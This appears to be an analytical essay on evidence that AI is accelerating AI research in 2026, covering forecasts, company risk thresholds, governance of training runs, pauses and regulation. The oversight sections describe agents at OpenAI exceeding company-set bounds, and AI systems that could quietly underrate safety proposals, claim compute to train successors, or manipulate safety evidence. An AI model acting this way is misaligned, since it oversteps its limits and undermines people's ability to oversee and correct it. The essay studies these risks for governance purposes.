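Kwa's estimate from code output is more conservative. His central figure for researcher uplift from coding agents was about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Under Cotra's square-root rule, methods would then improve about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, which is at the bottom of the range METR would not find surprising. Part of the difference from Cotra's estimate must come from timing, since Kwa's data end in June and models have improved since. His figure also covers only coding, so it does not contradict hers, but her estimate depends on AI doing a lot besides writing code.

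### Other ways to explain a faster year

A single jump could produce the same yearly total as a lasting acceleration. If one unusually good model added 14 points and progress otherwise continued at 15 points a year, the total gain that year would be 29 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue for this from the public models alone, with a jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. That is good evidence against a lone jump at Mythos, but weaker evidence against two or three jumps close together.

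A lasting acceleration need not come from AI labour, either. Epoch AI had earlier fitted several kinds of curve to past results and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of its four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, an approach that people developed. A similar advance in late 2025 would look the same in the index as automated research, and METR's view that non-AI factors mattered at the start is compatible with such an advance.

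It is harder for outsiders to rule out that developers tuned their models to the benchmarks. Anthropic chose the tests in AECI, and most of them have clear goals and checkable results, which makes them the easiest kind of task to train on. Models now score close to the maximum on many of these tests, so recent gains on the index depend on a shrinking set of hard ones. METR says that the link between the index and broader real-world ability is uncertain. This concern is worth taking seriously because, in the tests of open-ended research, models that did very well with a clear score to aim for did badly without one.

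Revenue is a check on AI progress that companies can't inflate by training models on test questions, but it can mislead in another way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, which would increase the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster.

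That leaves compute. Training compute was already growing before the pace changed, so it could explain the change only if it began growing faster. METR says it has ruled this out for training compute. But a company that acquired chips for experiments faster than before would also find better methods sooner. METR looked at several other inputs, including hiring and data, before making its 80% guess, so it may have accounted for experiment compute too, but the redactions make it impossible to tell.

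Several of these causes may together explain the remaining 20%. None seems likely to account for the whole change by itself, unless the true speed-up is close to the bottom of METR's range.

### Forecasters change their minds

The assessment surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Their preferred method took the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracted one so that no help counted as zero, and extrapolated the growth of the result. Less than three months later, the same group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Our timelines have shortened".

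They also put the AI-driven speed-up at a factor of 1.7, matching the calculation above. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the most aggressive of their forecasts, and even he gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. It also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the same group's scenario in which an intelligence explosion occurs in 2027.

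All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. They used several methods to reach their new forecast.

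| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

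Only the last row allows automation to speed up progress further. The others extend recent trends without any new acceleration from automation, so most of the change in their forecasts depends on the recent pace being real and lasting another year, not on a runaway loop. The February date is also fragile, since it moved later when they kept only runs that also showed a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

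Several rows rely on Anthropic's figures for a single year, so the rows agree more closely than five independent methods would. The group says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors. It could not firmly establish why its earlier model was wrong, so it is hard to know how much to trust the corrected one.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's report, and pointed out that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully replaced its researchers.

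### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra thinks that if the trend simply continues, with better AI speeding up research and research producing better AI, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Experts at a July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about how likely such a rapid acceleration was, and some observers at the time saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software. METR's figures make that view harder to defend, but they don't settle how likely a rapid acceleration is.

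Cotra's own arithmetic implies that quadrupling the old pace would take more than five times as much uplift as doubling it. In the example where compute and methods each supplied two doublings a year, four times the old pace would be 16 doublings a year. Compute would still supply two, so methods would have to supply 14, seven times as many as at first. By the square-root rule, that takes 49 times the original labour, compared with nine times for doubling the pace. Offsetting harder ideas would take further uplift.

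AI could add a great deal of labour, because Claude was still not leading a large part of Anthropic's work in August and could be given more of it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The dispute depends on this finding, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which makes it among the hardest of METR's findings to check.

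Progress could also double without AI sustaining it. Kwa points out that compute for AI is tripling each year, which alone would raise research input about 1.6-fold a year. If a company's compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as fast, its research would go 5.1 times as fast. AI would account for a factor of 2 and the added compute for a factor of 2.55. The company's research would slow down if its suppliers stopped delivering chips.

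Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop, one that needs no extra people or chips, would require research productivity to rise by 15% per index point. For a rough comparison, the staff reports put uplift at four-fold in March and 12-fold in the autumn. With the index rising by 29 points a year, that is a gain of about 7% a point. If AI had given no useful help a year earlier and all 12-fold uplift came within those 29 points, the gain would be about 9%. Both figures are well below 15%, even though the calculations assume that the staff reports are accurate and count only labour, and an increase in labour raises research output by a smaller proportion. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's have the same scale, and Lifland and colleagues think that the uplift from each point has been growing.

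A better experiment would give similar teams the same research problem and chips but a different generation of AI for each team, as METR's pilot did on a small scale. The pilot's 1.8-fold gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would meet the 15% standard if the two models were about four index points apart, but would fall far short if they were ten points apart. Experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with each generation, on problems closer to frontier research than speeding up a script.

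A developer could run the same test on its own records by tracking how quickly its researchers find compute multipliers, how many staff it has, and how many chips they use for experiments. If the rate of discovery kept rising after hiring and chip purchases levelled off, the loop would be sustaining itself. Anthropic appears to have much of this information already, since the evidence that METR saw but could not publish included estimates of algorithmic progress.

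## Who decides on the next training run

With faster research, a company decides sooner whether to train another model. AI agents can propose the design and run the training, but company leaders still commit the money and chips. Developers publish much more about who judges a model's risks than about who sets its budget, so outsiders know more about who can reject a model than about who chooses to train it.

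### Who can refuse

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The assessment needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors, such as the argument that rivals' models would create most of the danger anyway.

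The chief executive and the officer can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic has already changed its central promise this way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. It does not commit to following those stricter measures alone.

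The trust's power has limits too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and concludes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which takes control only once enough founders have left.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. So at both companies, the executives who want the next model also make the first judgement on whether it is safe to build.

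Employees also have some influence. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. They could also refuse to work on a model, which would have more effect while the company still needs thousands of people to build one.

A company makes part of the decision years earlier, when it orders chips. Rijo reported that Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion and quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If the board cancelled a training run, the company could sell the computing time to customers instead, but it would still owe the money. Its investors also expect better models. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI build better AI, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

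### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
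- This is also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' gains into one, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain would be 9², or 81-fold. At METR's figure of 1.97 times the rate, it would be about 76-fold. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

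*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's prospectus and shows that the company changed its account of the threshold several times in two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The next day, it said that the company itself had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the gains it expected from later models, not on what it had seen current models do.

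METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed this early warning line, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of the acceleration that Anthropic had crossed the threshold before it said so.

It makes sense to act on an expectation, because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over and the models it produced may be doing the next round. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the evidence it had METR leave out.

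### What happens once a company crosses a line

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, more systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards.

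Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor any insider, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic promises a full external review whenever a risk report both covers "highly capable" models (those past the threshold) and omits from its public version information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see almost everything and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential details. This would improve on some earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, notes that Anthropic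 could have vetoed it, although the company removed nothing. Anthropic could also redact METR's assessment of the acceleration, but METR had the right to tell readers if it did.

It is unclear whether the November statement triggers this promise. The promise applies to models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its statement on models it has not yet built. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

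OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it fully automates AI research. Signs of this are an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

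| Threshold | Pace of progress it implies | Company's judgement in 2026 | What the company plans or promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Twice the old pace, or full replacement of research staff | Met in November, by expectation | More logging, security and alignment testing, and outside review |
| OpenAI, High | None stated | Not reached by GPT-5.6 in July | Stronger security |
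| OpenAI, Critical | Five times the old pace, or a superhuman research agent | Not reached by GPT-5.6 in July | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's top threshold is much further away. At five times the old pace, the ninefold annual gain in Anthropic's example would become about 59,000-fold. But OpenAI's High threshold may be close. The automated research intern the company announced in September resembles the assistant in its definition of that threshold, though agents still often needed human help with longer tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff could solve in hours or days.

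A promise to halt also depends on who can end the halt. OpenAI writes its own standard for adequate safeguards. When it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, it strengthened the model's protections and released it within weeks. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the model and approved the new protections.

### Where the work waits for people

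Formal approval takes little of anyone's time. Most delays come from ordinary work that hasn't sped up as much as coding has.

Code review is one example at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would now need 40 hours to read them with the same care. Claude already does a first review of every change and could take over the whole review. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that people would then lose their familiarity with the code, and with it the skill to find errors.

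They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation could narrow this gap. AI agents leave detailed records, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code also have more time for checking. However, the company may prefer them to spend that time building a better model, which increases the amount of checking needed.

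**Choosing between ideas** has become harder too. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. An AI could save a lot of time by ranking them, but whoever makes the shortlist has much of the power. If an AI ranks 1,000 proposals and managers read only the top 20, they can reject any of those but will never see the other 980. An AI that slightly underrated safety projects could change the company's direction without overruling anyone. Managers could guard against this by also reading a random sample of the lower-ranked proposals.

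Compute is scarce partly because customers use the same chips as researchers. A scheduling program can assign idle chips to experiments overnight, and an AI could probably allocate the whole stock more efficiently than people do. I would be slowest to hand over the job of allocating chips, because an AI would need them most to train a successor of its own.

The company would need to limit the total compute its agents use, as well as the size of each job. Suppose agents could start any job under 1,000 chip-hours without asking. It would take 250,000 such jobs to use as much compute as a $500 million training run. Small jobs can't replace pretraining, which needs thousands of connected chips at once, but many of them together could do a lot of post-training on an existing model.

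Safety evaluation has deadlines designed for slower progress. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can work on research in the meantime. Outside reviewers also get about 30 days. If progress were ten times faster, 30 days would bring as much progress as ten months did before, and three months would bring as much as two and a half years did.

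AI can run and grade many of the tests, and developers already rely on it for this. But people would then depend on AI systems for evidence of whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this stage consider whether its models have manipulated much of the key evidence. This risk is a strong reason to keep some tests that people design, run and understand themselves, even if doing so delays a model.

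Handing over all four jobs would also reduce the number of people who could object. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. A chief executive who needs 5,000 researchers has to persuade most of them that the next model is a good idea, but one who needs 50 can replace those who disagree.

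Keeping the right to approve something does not guarantee control over it. In July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI acted beyond the bounds the company had set for them.

### Why refusing alone achieves little

Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. If Anthropic's leaders decided that the next model was too dangerous to train and paused, its rivals would continue, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic would have less influence over what they did. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but that doesn't make it wrong. Several developers are close enough to the frontier that none of them can stop the others by pausing.

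A company can more easily refuse to release a model than refuse to train one. When Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, it gave up some sales but still got the model's help with research. If it had not trained Model 2, it would have given up both.

A company in the lead can wait longer. If it is six months ahead, it can spend close to six months on safety work before a rival catches up. Anthropic has promised to use a lead in roughly this way. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

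The condition may never be met. Developers keep their best models secret for months, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence of what its competitors were about to build. More openness about internal models would help a careful leading developer as well as the public, because the developer would know how long it could wait.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Brinsa reports that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But Scientific American describes a suspicion that such warnings are a business strategy to attract regulation to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. It quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he saw no real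 cause for concern, since progress might or might not speed up. METR's assessment has since made his doubt harder to sustain, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic would really stop if it could.

### What a joint pause would need

A joint pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries. They would need to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and each would need to know that the others had stopped. Anthropic compares this with nuclear arms control, where countries have checked that others kept their promises but took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead.

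The chips that train a model or run AI systems that do research can also serve customers, and few governments would want to switch off services that a billion people use. Inspectors would therefore need to know what kind of work the chips were doing, which they couldn't learn just by counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend preparing verification tools before anyone signs an agreement, along with procedures that would let data centres pause particular AI research jobs while other work continued.

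On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of agreement, in which developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Progress could continue in steps, and developers would not have to agree now on where it should end.

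Such limits need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model's perplexity is 10 if it gives each actual next word a one-in-ten chance, and 5 if it gives each a one-in-five chance, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and unlike most tests, it doesn't become too easy as models improve.

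Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This is especially relevant to successors, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while automating its laboratory. A limit based on several measures, including the pace of research, would be harder to evade, though also harder to agree on.

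### Laws and reporting

Existing law only partly covers how AI companies use AI internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. But it does not require them to report how much of their research is done by AI or how fast their models are improving, and the state cannot use it to stop a training run.

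The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo gives arguments for and against reading the Act to cover a model that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper identify another gap, that a one-time assessment can miss later changes to an internal system still being developed.

Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify what companies should measure. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send governments and independent auditors standard reports on what might hold back an intelligence explosion, whether one has begun, and how well people oversee the AI systems involved. The reports on oversight would include how a company decides to give an internal model wider access and where it uses AI in high-stakes research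 decisions.

Companies could share some of this information in confidence, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight, the division of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. These figures could give early warning. If the share of Anthropic's R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work rose from July's 12% to 50% within a few months, a government would know that the company had changed how it worked, even without a new model release.

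Reports can be incomplete, so Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants. Governments could require safeguards before a company expands its automated research, or limit how fast capabilities may increase. This would let someone outside the company block a successor model.

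Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government with such a power could use badly designed rules to slow every developer except one it favoured. It could also delay valuable medical research for little gain in safety. Reporting requirements carry less of this risk, so it seems reasonable to introduce them first. But governments would need to decide in advance how to act on the information. If AI progress ran at ten times its old pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after as much progress as once took twenty years.
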